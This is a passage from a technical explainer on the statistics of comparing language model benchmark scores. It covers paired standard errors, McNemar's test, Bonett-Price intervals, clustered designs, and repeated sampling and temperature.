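When each item is scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the product of the two models' scores is 1 only if both are right. The covariance is therefore the share of items that both get right minus the product of the two accuracies. For our models that is 0.730 − 0.82 × 0.79 = 0.0822. The variance of the difference on one item is 0.1476 + 0.1659 − 2 × 0.0822 = 0.1491. Dividing by the 1,000 items and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.22 percentage points, compared with 1.77 for the unpaired calculation.

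Miller points out that the covariance arises only because the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both models. Chance variation in a model's answers to the same question, which it may solve on one try and miss on the next, is unrelated between models. Pairing can therefore remove some of the question variance but none of the answer variance.

### The standard error from the discordant counts

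There is a quicker way to get the same number. Subtract B's score from A's on every item. The difference is +1 on the b items that only A gets right, −1 on the c items that only B gets right, and 0 everywhere else. These differences have a mean of (b − c)/n, which is the gap. Their squares have a mean of (b + c)/n. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean, and dividing by n and taking the root gives

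SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n.

With b = 90 and c = 60, the expression under the root is 150 − 0.9 = 149.1, so the standard error is 12.2/1,000, or 1.22 points. The gap is 2.46 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.69 in the unpaired calculation.

The term (b − c)²/n is tiny unless one model is far ahead, so the standard error depends almost entirely on how many items the models disagree about. If their successes were unrelated, A alone would be right on 0.82 × 0.21 of the items and B alone on 0.18 × 0.79, or about 314 discordant items in 1,000. Putting 314 into the formula gives the unpaired standard error of 1.77 points. The unpaired interval would therefore be correct if A and B disagreed on 314 items, but they disagree on fewer than half that many.

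Items with partial credit need only a small change. Miller takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item, computes the sample standard deviation of these differences, and divides it by √n. An analyst who has no item-level data but knows the correlation between the two models' item scores can use

SE_gap = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B ).

The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. For A and B, it is 0.53. Miller asks developers to publish these correlations along with the paired differences and their standard errors, so that readers can do this calculation.

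When the two models have equal variances, the variance of the gap is the unpaired variance multiplied by one minus the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance in half. In Miller's example, two models have item scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each model's variance is 1/12, their sum is 1/6, and the covariance is 1/24. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 1/12. Miller gives 1/9 and reports a reduction of one third, an arithmetic error that understates the benefit of pairing.

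### McNemar's test

The same two counts give a significance test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If two models are equally accurate, a discordant item is as likely to favor one as the other, so the discordant items behave like tosses of a fair coin. In 150 tosses we expect 75 heads, with a standard deviation of √150/2 = 6.1. A's 90 wins are 15 above the expected number, or 2.45 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of this,

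(b − c)² / (b + c) = 900/150 = 6.0,

and the analyst compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, whose 5% cutoff is 3.84. A split at least this uneven would happen in about 1.4% of repetitions if the models were equally accurate. Some textbooks subtract 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, to allow for the fact that counts are whole numbers. That gives 5.6 and a probability of 1.8%.

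McNemar's test and the paired interval nearly always agree on a benchmark of this size. They differ only in the small term (b − c)²/n, which the test omits because it assumes equal accuracies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives the same z-score from the variance of the differences, from the coin-toss argument, and from a bootstrap that resamples questions with both models' answers kept together. The bootstrap is therefore no more accurate here. Resampling each model's results separately would give the unpaired standard error instead.

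The 850 items on which A and B agree do not affect McNemar's statistic. If the benchmark's makers added 1,000 easy items that both models always solve, the gap would shrink from 3.0 to 1.5 points and its standard error from 1.22 to 0.61, but the statistic would still be 6.0. A large benchmark that both models answer almost entirely correctly may contain few items that distinguish them.

### Limits when only the totals are known

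A reader who has only the two totals cannot calculate the paired standard error, but can work out its lowest and highest possible values. The difference b − c is 820 − 790 = 30, so the only unknown is the sum b + c.

The number of discordant items, b + c, is smallest when A also gets right every item that B gets right. Then b is 30 and c is 0, and the standard error is √(30 − 0.9)/1,000, or 0.54 points. The number is largest when the models never fail on the same item. B then answers all 180 of A's failed items correctly, and A answers all 210 of B's correctly, so b + c is 390 and the standard error is √(390 − 0.9)/1,000, or 1.97 points. In general, the minimum number of discordant items is the difference between the two models' totals of right answers. The maximum is their combined number of wrong answers or their combined number of right answers, whichever is smaller.

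| Discordant items | Correlation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (fewest possible) | 0.91 | 0.54 | +1.9 to +4.1 |
| 150 (A and B) | 0.53 | 1.22 | +0.6 to +5.4 |
| 314 (unrelated successes) | 0 | 1.77 | −0.5 to +6.5 |
| 390 (most possible) | −0.24 | 1.97 | −0.9 to +6.9 |

The unpaired interval is too wide when the correlation is positive and too narrow when it is negative. For A and B, it could be more than three times as wide as it should be, but at most about 10% too narrow. Two models that are each right about 80% of the time must succeed on mostly the same questions, so their results cannot be strongly negatively correlated. Models near 50% can have a stronger negative correlation, so the unpaired interval can understate the uncertainty by more. If each solved exactly the half of the test that the other failed, the correct standard error would be 1.4 times the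 unpaired one, though two general-purpose models are unlikely to behave like this.

These limits sometimes settle a comparison without any item-level data. For example, Zhang and Niu used only the totals to test a gain from 63.5% to 81.2% on 1,399 questions. The interval for that gain is widest if the two versions never failed on the same question. Even then it runs from 13.9 to 21.5 points, so the gain is significant whatever the pattern of agreement. The totals are not enough to determine whether A's lead over B is significant. The lead is significant if the models disagree on at most 234 items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25 or more. Finding out whether two models are likely to be that similar requires data.

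### How similar models are in practice

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a benchmark of labeled photographs. In the average pair, both classifiers were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images. If they had made their mistakes independently, they would have matched on only 62%. The share of discordant images was therefore 15% instead of 38%, a reduction similar to the one in our example. Mania and colleagues argued that this similarity helped explain why ImageNet still ranked models reliably after years of heavy reuse.

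Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reached a related conclusion about MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers had used its 10,000 test images for some 25 years. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed 50,000 more test images that had never been distributed and tested well-known methods on them. Error rates differed somewhat on the new images, but the ranking of the methods mostly held. They attributed this to the advantage of comparing classifiers on the same digits.

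One of their examples shows how large that advantage can be. A first classifier misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and a second misreads 170. The first misreads 40 digits that the second gets right, and the second misreads 10 that the first gets right. If we treat the error rates of 2.0% and 1.7% as independent, they differ by 1.6 standard errors, which is not significant. The paired calculation gives 30/√50, or 4.2 standard errors. The difference is 30 items, as in our example, but the evidence is much stronger because these classifiers disagree on only 50 items instead of 150.

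For language models, Wang has the broadest evidence. He collected millions of question-level results from public leaderboards and from controlled experiments, and computed the paired standard error for every pair of models on each benchmark. He plotted only pairs whose gap was below five standard errors, since nobody needs an interval to tell the others apart. On benchmark after benchmark, the paired standard error of the gap was close to the standard error of one model's own score:

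SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A).

For two similar models, the unpaired standard error is √2 times SE(A), while the paired standard error is typically about SE(A), so the unpaired interval is about 1.4 times too wide. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' item scores. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, if both models solve about half, the gap must be about 11 percentage points to be significant in an unpaired comparison and about 8 in a paired one.

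A correlation of 0.5 is high compared with the 0.19 in the invented test, where the success rates were 90% on easy items and 50% on hard ones. To reach 0.5, most items must be ones that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, which is the pattern Wang found. He assumes that two models of similar accuracy p have the same success probability u on each question, and that they succeed or fail independently given u. He also assumes that u varies between questions according to a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which is concentrated near 0 and 1. When p is 50%, only a third of the questions have a success probability between 25% and 75%.

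The rule follows from this assumption. On a question with success probability u, each model's score has variance u(1 − u), so the difference has variance 2u(1 − u). Under this beta distribution, the average of u(1 − u) is p(1 − p)/2, so the average variance of the difference is p(1 − p), which is the variance of a single model's score. Wang found that the distribution fitted the real spread of difficulty well. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, the rule held whether the models answered with a lot of randomness or a little.

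Wang attributes the regularity to developers training language models on similar data with similar methods. That is a reason to expect it to continue, but it isn't a statistical guarantee, and Wang lists some exceptions. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near the level of random guessing have a paired standard error closer to the unpaired one, because two models that guess have no reason to be right on the same questions. Two results from a system called SWE-Fixer on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, also departed from the pattern. Wang traces this to a deterministic filter that replaced a fresh answer from the model. Two results built on the same answers would presumably agree more often than two generated separately. All of Wang's data come from items graded right or wrong, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to partial credit.

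The rule is useful when a developer has published only the totals. For A and B it gives a standard error of 1.21 points if we use A's score and 1.29 if we use B's, so the interval is +0.6 to +5.4 or +0.5 to +5.5. After rounding, the first interval is the same as the one from the actual counts. But I would not base a close decision on the rule, because it estimates how much two models probably disagree, and two particular models may disagree more. If the sign of the lower limit matters, it is worth asking for the item-level results.

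Closely related models can be far more alike than Wang's typical pair. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, trained seven language models further on Arabic dialects and tested each one before and after on 100 reading-comprehension questions in each of six other languages. The paired standard errors ranged from 18% of the unpaired ones, for a model that kept nearly all its answers after the training, to 91%, where pairing hardly helped. If the accuracies before and after are similar, that range corresponds to correlations from roughly 0.97 down to 0.17.

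This variety also means that each pair of models has its own paired standard error, so a leaderboard cannot in general print one for each model. To give each model its own error bar, some leaderboards compare every model with one fixed reference model and report the uncertainty of that comparison. Wang objects that if two nearly identical models both differ greatly from the reference, each gets a wide error bar even though the gap between them has a small standard error. He thinks the practice does little harm for most language models, because the standard errors are so predictable, but it would mislead anyone comparing two versions of the same model.

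### Tests with few disagreements

The paired formula relies on a normal approximation, whose quality depends more on the number of discordant items than on the length of the test. Suppose two models answer 1,000 items and disagree on only four, all in A's favor. The formula gives an interval of +0.01 to +0.79 points, which excludes zero. But if the models were equally accurate, all four disagreements would favor the same model one time in eight, so the evidence is weak.

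Yadav and Bottou write that four additional errors in 10,000 are enough to call one classifier worse than another. By their formula, this holds only if the classifiers disagree on exactly four digits and the same one is wrong every time. If they disagree on six digits, with one wrong on five and the other on one, the difference is still four but no longer passes their test. Even the four-digit case misses their 5% standard. If the classifiers were equally accurate, a given one would be wrong on all four digits by chance 1 time in 16, or 6.25%.

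In real comparisons, too, one or two questions can decide whether the interval excludes zero. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models that Haj Ahmed and colleagues trained, rose from 75 to 81 right answers out of 100 in Amharic, which they single out as the one clear gain among the models that were already strong. An unpaired interval would be −5.5 to +17.5 points. The paired interval excludes zero only if the gain consists of six improvements and no losses, or seven improvements and one loss. If improvements and losses were equally likely, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be 3% in the first case and 7% in the second. Haj Ahmed and colleagues say they use their intervals as descriptions, not as significance tests.

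In 2012 the statisticians Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simple repair. Add 1 to b, 1 to c and 2 to n, then apply the usual paired formula. The interval is

(b − c)/(n + 2) ± 1.96 √( b + c + 2 − (b − c)²/(n + 2) ) / (n + 2).

The two imaginary disagreements, one in favor of each model, pull the estimate slightly toward zero and keep the standard error from becoming too small. For the Amharic result, the Bonett-Price interval is +0.6 to +11.2 with six improvements and no losses, and −0.1 to +11.9 with seven improvements and one loss. It excludes zero only in the first case, which agrees with the exact probabilities.

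In the earlier short test, A gets 20 out of 20 and B gets 17. A never fails, so b is 3 and c is 0, and the ordinary paired interval is −0.6 to +30.6 points. This equals the unpaired interval because A's results don't vary and so can't correlate with B's. The Bonett-Price interval is −5.5 to +32.7. If both models get all 20 items right, the Bonett-Price interval is −12.6 to +12.6, while the ordinary formula again gives 0 to 0. For our A and B on 1,000 items, the Bonett-Price adjustment doesn't change the interval at one decimal place.

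Two groups have used simulation to test intervals for paired comparisons on short tests. Bowyer and colleagues drew each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1, as they had for independent models, but made the two models' results correlated. For each item, they drew a pair of numbers from two correlated bell curves and counted a model as right if its number was above zero. They centered the curves to give each model its intended accuracy and chose the correlation at random, usually positive. They simulated tests of 3 to 100 items, and every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage far below the nominal level when the test was small.

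Their Bayesian method did well. It draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from the prior, weights each combination by how probable it makes the observed results, and takes the interval from the weighted draws. They recommend it over the Bayesian method for independent models because it can give narrower intervals, but they consider the independent version a reasonable substitute and easier to program.

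Arawjo (2026) tested the Bonett-Price interval, which Bowyer and colleagues did not, in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. He was choosing the default methods for evalstats, a free Python package. He simulated paired right-or-wrong results on tests of 15 to 100 items, with accuracies from 2% to 98% and several degrees of similarity between the models. Some simulations were built so that nearly all the disagreements favored one model. He also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the results on the full benchmark as the true values.

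| Method for nominal 95% intervals | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any scenario | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 18.6 |
| May-Johnson, adjusted | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21.4 |
| Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method | 97.4% | 89.0% | 26.7 |
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26.1 |

On the invented data, the bootstrap's coverage was only 63% with 15 items and 89% with 100. It did better on samples from real benchmarks, where coverage rose from 83% with 15 items to about 95% with 80, so the lopsided scenarios in the invented data account for part of its poor average. Such data could still occur in practice, for example when a new version of a model fixes several failures and introduces none.

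Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval because its coverage never fell below 90% in any scenario, invented or real, though it is somewhat wider than necessary. The adjusted May-Johnson interval, another formula for paired proportions, was about 5 points narrower on average and still covered the true difference more than 95% of the time overall, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage dropped to 80% in the worst case. The Bonett-Price interval also detected real differences slightly less often, in 20% of the simulations compared with 23% for May-Johnson. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an automatic default, since a user of the package cannot know in advance which scenario applies.

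Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test for a p-value to go with the interval. It uses the exact coin-toss probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed split, because the fully exact test tends to give p-values that are too large when there are few tosses. For A and B, the mid-p value is 1.4%, the same as in the ordinary McNemar test. The two recommended methods can disagree in borderline cases. For seven improvements and one loss, the mid-p value is 3.9%, but the Bonett-Price interval just includes zero.

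The Bayesian method came close to Bonett-Price in these simulations, but Arawjo reports that it deteriorates on tests of more than about 125 items. This is probably because it draws its combinations from the prior. As the data grow, fewer of the 10,000 draws fall near the values that explain the results, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. Drawing more combinations would help but take more computing time. The Bonett-Price formula has no such limit and fits in one spreadsheet cell, so it is the more practical choice when both models have answered the same right-or-wrong questions.

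## When questions come in groups or are answered several times

Suppose the benchmark is a reading test with 200 passages and five questions about each. The paired interval of +0.6 to +5.4 points treats the 1,000 questions as independent draws, but the benchmark's makers sampled 200 passages. If the score differences between A and B are moderately correlated within a passage, the interval widens to −0.2 to +6.2 points, and A's lead is no longer statistically significant.

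### Why related questions carry less information

A model that has missed two questions about a passage will probably miss the third too, so we learn less from the third question than from one about a new passage. This also affects the gap between models. If A handles legal prose better than B, A will tend to win several of the five questions on a legal passage, so each legal passage added to the test moves the gap by several questions at once.

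Let v be the variance of the difference between A's and B's scores on one item, and r the correlation between the differences on two items from the same passage. For a passage with m questions, the sum of the differences has variance

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the questions were independent, the variance of their sum would be only mv. The remaining m(m − 1)rv is the covariance rv counted once for each ordered pair of questions. Clustering therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, and the standard error by the square root of that factor. Survey statisticians call the variance factor the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

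With five questions per passage and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1.8. This raises the standard error of the gap from 1.22 to 1.64 points, which gives the interval of −0.2 to +6.2. The lead would still be significant if r were below about 0.14. If r were 1, the five differences within each passage would be identical, so each passage would count as a single item and the interval would be −2.4 to +8.4.

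The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect, here 1,000/1.8, or 556. The measured gap is therefore as precise as one from 556 unrelated questions. Asking ten questions per passage instead of five would raise the effective sample size only to 714, and no number of questions about these 200 passages could raise it above 200/0.2 = 1,000. Doubling the number of passages, still with five questions each, would raise it to 1,111.

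### The clustered standard error

An analyst with item-level results doesn't need to know r. Take the difference between the models on each item, subtract the overall gap, and add up the results within each passage to get a total T for that passage. The clustered standard error is

SE = √( sum of T² over all passages ) / n.

Miller gives this formula for paired comparisons, and a version for one model's score that replaces the difference on each item with the score on that item. If every cluster contains one item, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

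For example, take three passages on which A wins three questions and the models tie on the other twelve. If the wins fall in three different passages, each T is 1 − 5 × 0.03 = 0.85, and the three squares add up to 2.2. If all three wins fall in one passage, its T is 2.85, the other two are −0.15, and the squares add up to 8.2, so the same wins contribute almost four times as much to the variance. But if A's wins and losses tend to offset each other within passages, the clustered standard error is smaller than the ordinary one.

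A common alternative is a mixed-effects regression, which gives each passage its own random offset. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that it makes the same correction as Miller's formula when all pairs of questions within a cluster are equally correlated. When some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't, the regression uses one pooled estimate of the correlation, whereas Miller's formula works directly from the data.

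Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. DROP contains questions about paragraphs, and answering them requires steps such as counting. RACE-H is a reading test taken from school exams, and MGSM consists of grade-school math problems, each in ten languages. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the square of the measured ratio, and the design-effect formula then gives a rough value of r.

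| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Effective sample size | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 2,890 | 0.09 |

By this measure RACE-H is a much more precise test than DROP, although it has about a third as many questions. It has nearly twice as many passages, and a model's results on questions about the same RACE-H passage are only weakly related.

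These ratios apply to the standard error of a single model's score, not to that of a gap. Difficulty that both models share largely cancels out of the difference, so the differences are usually less correlated within a passage than the scores are. For a gap, r therefore has to be estimated from the paired differences. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models each answered 120 prompts five times. The design effect for the overall rate of the behaviour under study was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. The paper does not apply this factor to comparisons between the models, because using the same prompts for every model makes those comparisons more precise.

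A dataset's effective sample size depends on the statistic being estimated. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes 1,000 rows of clustered document data that were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

### Recognising clusters

Benchmarks don't always come with their clusters labeled. One way to identify them is to ask what the benchmark's builders would sample again if they made a second version. If they would find new passages and write several questions about each, the passages are clusters. This follows a principle that *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues: the need to adjust for clustering depends on how the data were sampled, and correlation within groups is not enough to establish it.

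Coding benchmarks are the hardest to classify. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real software problem from one of 12 code repositories. One repository, Django, supplies 46% of the tasks, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). An analyst can treat the repositories as fixed and the tasks within them as independent draws when measuring how well a model repairs these 12 projects, but should treat each repository as a cluster when measuring how well it repairs software in general. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tried both approaches on groups of models that the data could not separate. The results were stable when the mix of repositories was fixed, but the leading group changed on some versions of SWE-bench when whole repositories varied together.

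Django also makes the shortcut formula inaccurate. Kish's approximation for clusters of unequal size uses the average cluster size, which is 42 tasks here. But large clusters contribute far more pairs of related items than small ones, so it is better to average repository size over tasks instead of over repositories, which gives well over 100. With r = 0.05, the design effect is about 3 using the first average and about 7 using the second. The formula based on T handles unequal sizes automatically.

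Templates can produce thousands of questions from very little material. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) generated 6,690 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 expert-written rules for detecting faults. A model that knows the right action for a rule tends to answer most of that rule's questions correctly, and the correlation within a rule was about 0.9. The paper estimated an effective sample size of about 130, close to the number of rules. Accounting for this correlation widened the 95% interval from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5. Tests at the level of rules could not distinguish the top three models, which were within one point of each other.

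In agent benchmarks, one task often produces many scores. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) grades each turn of a long data-analysis session. Turns from the same task are not independent, so its bootstrap intervals for particular kinds of turn resample whole tasks. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants, runs each task several times. In a pilot, repeated trials of the same task had a correlation of 0.48, so *ClawsBench* also resamples tasks instead of trials.

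Some clusters have no label, such as near-duplicate questions that different people wrote separately. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) tests for them by converting each prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing the embeddings' Hopkins statistic, which is about 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clusters. Every benchmark it examined scored above 0.6. This is evidence of similar prompts, but similar prompts don't necessarily produce correlated errors, so checking whether the grouping matters requires the models' results.

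### Too few clusters

The clustered formula uses the clusters in the test to estimate how much results vary between clusters, and twelve repositories provide only twelve values of T. With few clusters, the estimate is noisy and tends to be too small. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb from the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that calls for about 50 clusters. It also says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the nominal 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time.

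A simple correction is to multiply the clustered variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and to replace 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With 200 passages, this makes almost no difference. With 25 clusters, the multiplier is 2.06. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) used this method to test a small model after successive rounds of training on an exam of 889 items from 25 program templates. In one series of four training runs, the gains from the first two rounds were significant in every run, but the gain from the third was significant in only one.

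*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) simulated data resembling its own 12 to 15 cases. Nominal 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resampled whole cases contained the true rate 91% to 92% of the time, while t intervals based on the clustered standard error contained it 93% to 95% of the time. The t intervals were one to three points wider at each end, which seems acceptable given their better coverage.

With so few clusters, reasonable methods can still disagree. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compares two setups of a coding agent built on the same model, Qwen3.6. On SWE-bench Verified, one setup solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks, and resampling whole repositories gave an interval of 9.6 to 20.1, which excludes zero. That setup was ahead in six repositories, level in five and behind in none. If each setup were equally likely to win each of the six repositories without a tie, the probability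 that either would win all six is 3%. The paper's correction for running several tests raises this p-value to 6%, which just misses significance at the 5% level.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of up to 100 items and found that both the ordinary and the clustered intervals contained the true accuracy too rarely when data were scarce. In their simulations, each cluster has its own success probability, which varies around the model's overall accuracy. The prior for the spread between clusters implies strong correlation within clusters, with an average r of about 0.6. This is slightly above the value for DROP and far above the one for RACE-H, so the shortfall would probably be smaller on a test like RACE-H.

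Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian alternative works like their method for paired comparisons, except that each draw from the prior combines an overall accuracy with a spread between clusters. It needs only the number of questions and correct answers in each cluster, and it was the only method whose coverage was right at every test size. It had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumes, but it also did well when they fixed the true accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. Their code covers only one model's accuracy, so the t interval is easier to use for a paired gap with few clusters.

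If all the items in a test come from one source, no method can estimate from the results how the gap varies between sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), which covers benchmarks concentrated on two to ten sources, proposes estimating that variation from earlier results on other material.

### Question variance and answer variance

Evaluators often run a model several times on each question because its answers vary. Let p be the model's probability of solving a particular question, and P the average of p over all questions. The variance of a single right-or-wrong score on a randomly drawn question then has two parts:

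P(1 − P) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

The variance of p, which reflects differences in difficulty, is the question variance, Q. The average of p(1 − p), which reflects the model's inconsistency, is the answer variance, W. With K answers to each of n independent questions, the standard error of the score is

√( (Q + W/K) / n ) for the population target,

√( W / (nK) ) for the fixed-benchmark target.

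More answers shrink W/K toward zero but leave Q alone. The second formula has no Q because its questions are fixed.

Miller works through a case in which p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6. For the population target, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected.

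When a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, without writing out its reasoning, an evaluator can use the probability it assigns to the correct option as the score. This removes the answer variance entirely, as averaging over unlimited answers would, but needs only one run. It doesn't work when the model reasons first, because its final answer then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that run.

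### Counting repeated answers as extra questions

If a model answers 100 questions with this spread of difficulty 10 times each, its expected score is 50%. Treating the results as 1,000 independent items gives a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.6 points, which is wrong for both targets.

| Calculation | Standard error | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, as if there were 1,000 questions | 1.6 points | 3.1 points |
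| Correct for the population target | 3.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Correct for the fixed-benchmark target | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

For the population target, the ten answers to each question form a cluster. The correlation between answers in a cluster is the question variance divided by the total variance, (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3. The design effect is therefore 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4, and the pooled standard error is half what it should be. For the fixed-benchmark target, the pooled standard error is too large because it includes the spread in question difficulty as noise.

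The same answers are correlated for one target and independent for the other because the correlation comes only from drawing questions at random. Two tries at a randomly drawn question tend to succeed or fail together, since both depend on how hard that question is. Once the question is fixed, the tries are independent. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) measured the correlation that remains between tries at a fixed problem and found about 0.0007.

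In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the pooling error on real data. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically accepts or rejects each program. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. The pooled interval for its score was 8.6 points wide, while the correct interval was 18.2 points wide for the population target and 4.1 for the fixed-benchmark target. For the median model, the pooled interval was too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for new problems and too wide by a factor of 1.96 for these 99. Ye cites this result as a reason to build separate intervals for a fixed benchmark.

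In simulations modelled on three of these systems, pooled nominal 95% intervals contained the population accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time, but contained the fixed-benchmark accuracy at least 99.6% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also compared models by resampling problems, keeping all the models' results on each problem together. They could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on their leaderboard.

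Repeated runs made a single score only slightly more precise. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, so there was little answer variance to remove. The median correlation between runs of the same problem was 0.74, and unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues used a low randomness setting and warn that the narrowing could be greater at the settings common in other studies. The repeats did provide an estimate of the split between Q and W, which is needed to compute the fixed-benchmark interval. Two or three runs are enough for a rough estimate of that split.

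The correct standard error for the population target is easy to compute. The average of the K answers to each question serves as a partial-credit score, and the standard error is calculated from these scores across questions, or across clusters of questions. The variance of these averages already contains both Q and W/K.

An analyst who wants Q by itself has to subtract W/K from that variance. Wang tested the estimate without this step, using five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The estimated question variance of the difference between two models had a typical error of 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. More questions don't help, because each one contributes the same bias.

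### Why repeated answers matter more for a gap

In the median case of Zhou and colleagues, question variance was about three quarters of the total variance of a single score. Wang finds that answer variance usually dominates in paired comparisons. These findings are compatible because pairing reduces only the question variance. If two models each have this three-quarters split, answer variance makes up most of the variance of the difference once the models' success probabilities have a correlation above about 0.66 across questions. At that point their item scores have a correlation of 0.49, almost exactly the value that Wang's rule of thumb implies for a typical pair.

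On MATH500, Wang had about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For most pairs of models, the standard error from the choice of questions was less than half that from randomness in the answers, so randomness in the answers accounted for more than four fifths of the total variance. Averaging many answers per question would cut the standard error of the gap by more than half for these pairs. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging cuts the paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

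The public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard has one answer per task, so it can't be used to separate the question and answer parts of the standard error. Wang instead used two training runs that started from the same saved model and found that the question part was about a sixth of the answer part. With 36 answers per task, the total standard error would fall to about a quarter of its size with one answer. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score of the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5. This result is the most striking but also the least general, because two versions of one model find nearly the same tasks hard. Unrelated agents would presumably have a larger question part. Wang also leaves out clustering, which could matter on a benchmark with 12 repositories.

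A and B answered each question once, so their results don't reveal the split. Suppose that half the variance of their paired differences is answer variance, and that the gap stays at 3.0 points however many answers they give. Clustering by passage affects only the question part, because the randomness in one answer has nothing to do with the randomness in the next. The intervals would be:

| Target | One answer per question | Five answers | Unlimited answers |
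|---|---|---|---|
| Population (new passages) | −0.2 to +6.2 | +0.2 to +5.8 | +0.3 to +5.7 |
| Fixed benchmark (these 1,000 questions) | +1.3 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +3.8 | exactly +3.0 |

With one answer per question, model A's lead is statistically significant for this benchmark but not for reading questions in general. Five answers per question would be just enough to make it significant for both. After that, only adding new passages would narrow the interval much.

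The fixed-benchmark row applies only if separate answers are independent. In a long agent session, a chance mistake early on can spoil later turns, so the turns are not independent even when the task is fixed. The analyst then has to count the whole session as one answer, whichever target they choose.

Wang recommends averaging for controlled experiments with small expected effects, but uses invented examples to show that average accuracy can be the wrong thing to compare. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of solving each question and another has a 90% chance. If each gives many answers and submits the most common one, both can score close to 100%, despite the large gap in average accuracy. The ranking can even reverse when a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, picks out the correct answers. A model with a 10% chance of solving each question will eventually solve them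 all, while a model that always solves the same half of the questions stays at 50%, despite its much higher average. Averaging can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. With enough answers, a model that has a 61% chance on every question will test as significantly better than one with a 60% chance, so the analyst still has to judge whether one point matters.

### Lowering the temperature

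Miller advises against setting a model's temperature to zero to shrink the error bars, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At zero, the model always chooses the most probable word, so its answers hardly vary.

Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, it always gets a question right if that probability was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. The answer variance drops from 1/6 to 0, but the question variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total is 1/4 at both temperatures, so the error bar for the population target is no shorter. Averaging many answers per question could have brought the variance down toward 1/12 at the original temperature,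 but it doesn't reduce the variance at temperature zero.

Lowering the temperature to zero can also change the score. In Miller's other example, the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between one third and 1. Its expected accuracy is 67% at the original temperature and 75% at zero, because it now always answers correctly the questions it used to get right more than half the time. The 75% is therefore not an estimate of the model's accuracy at the original temperature.

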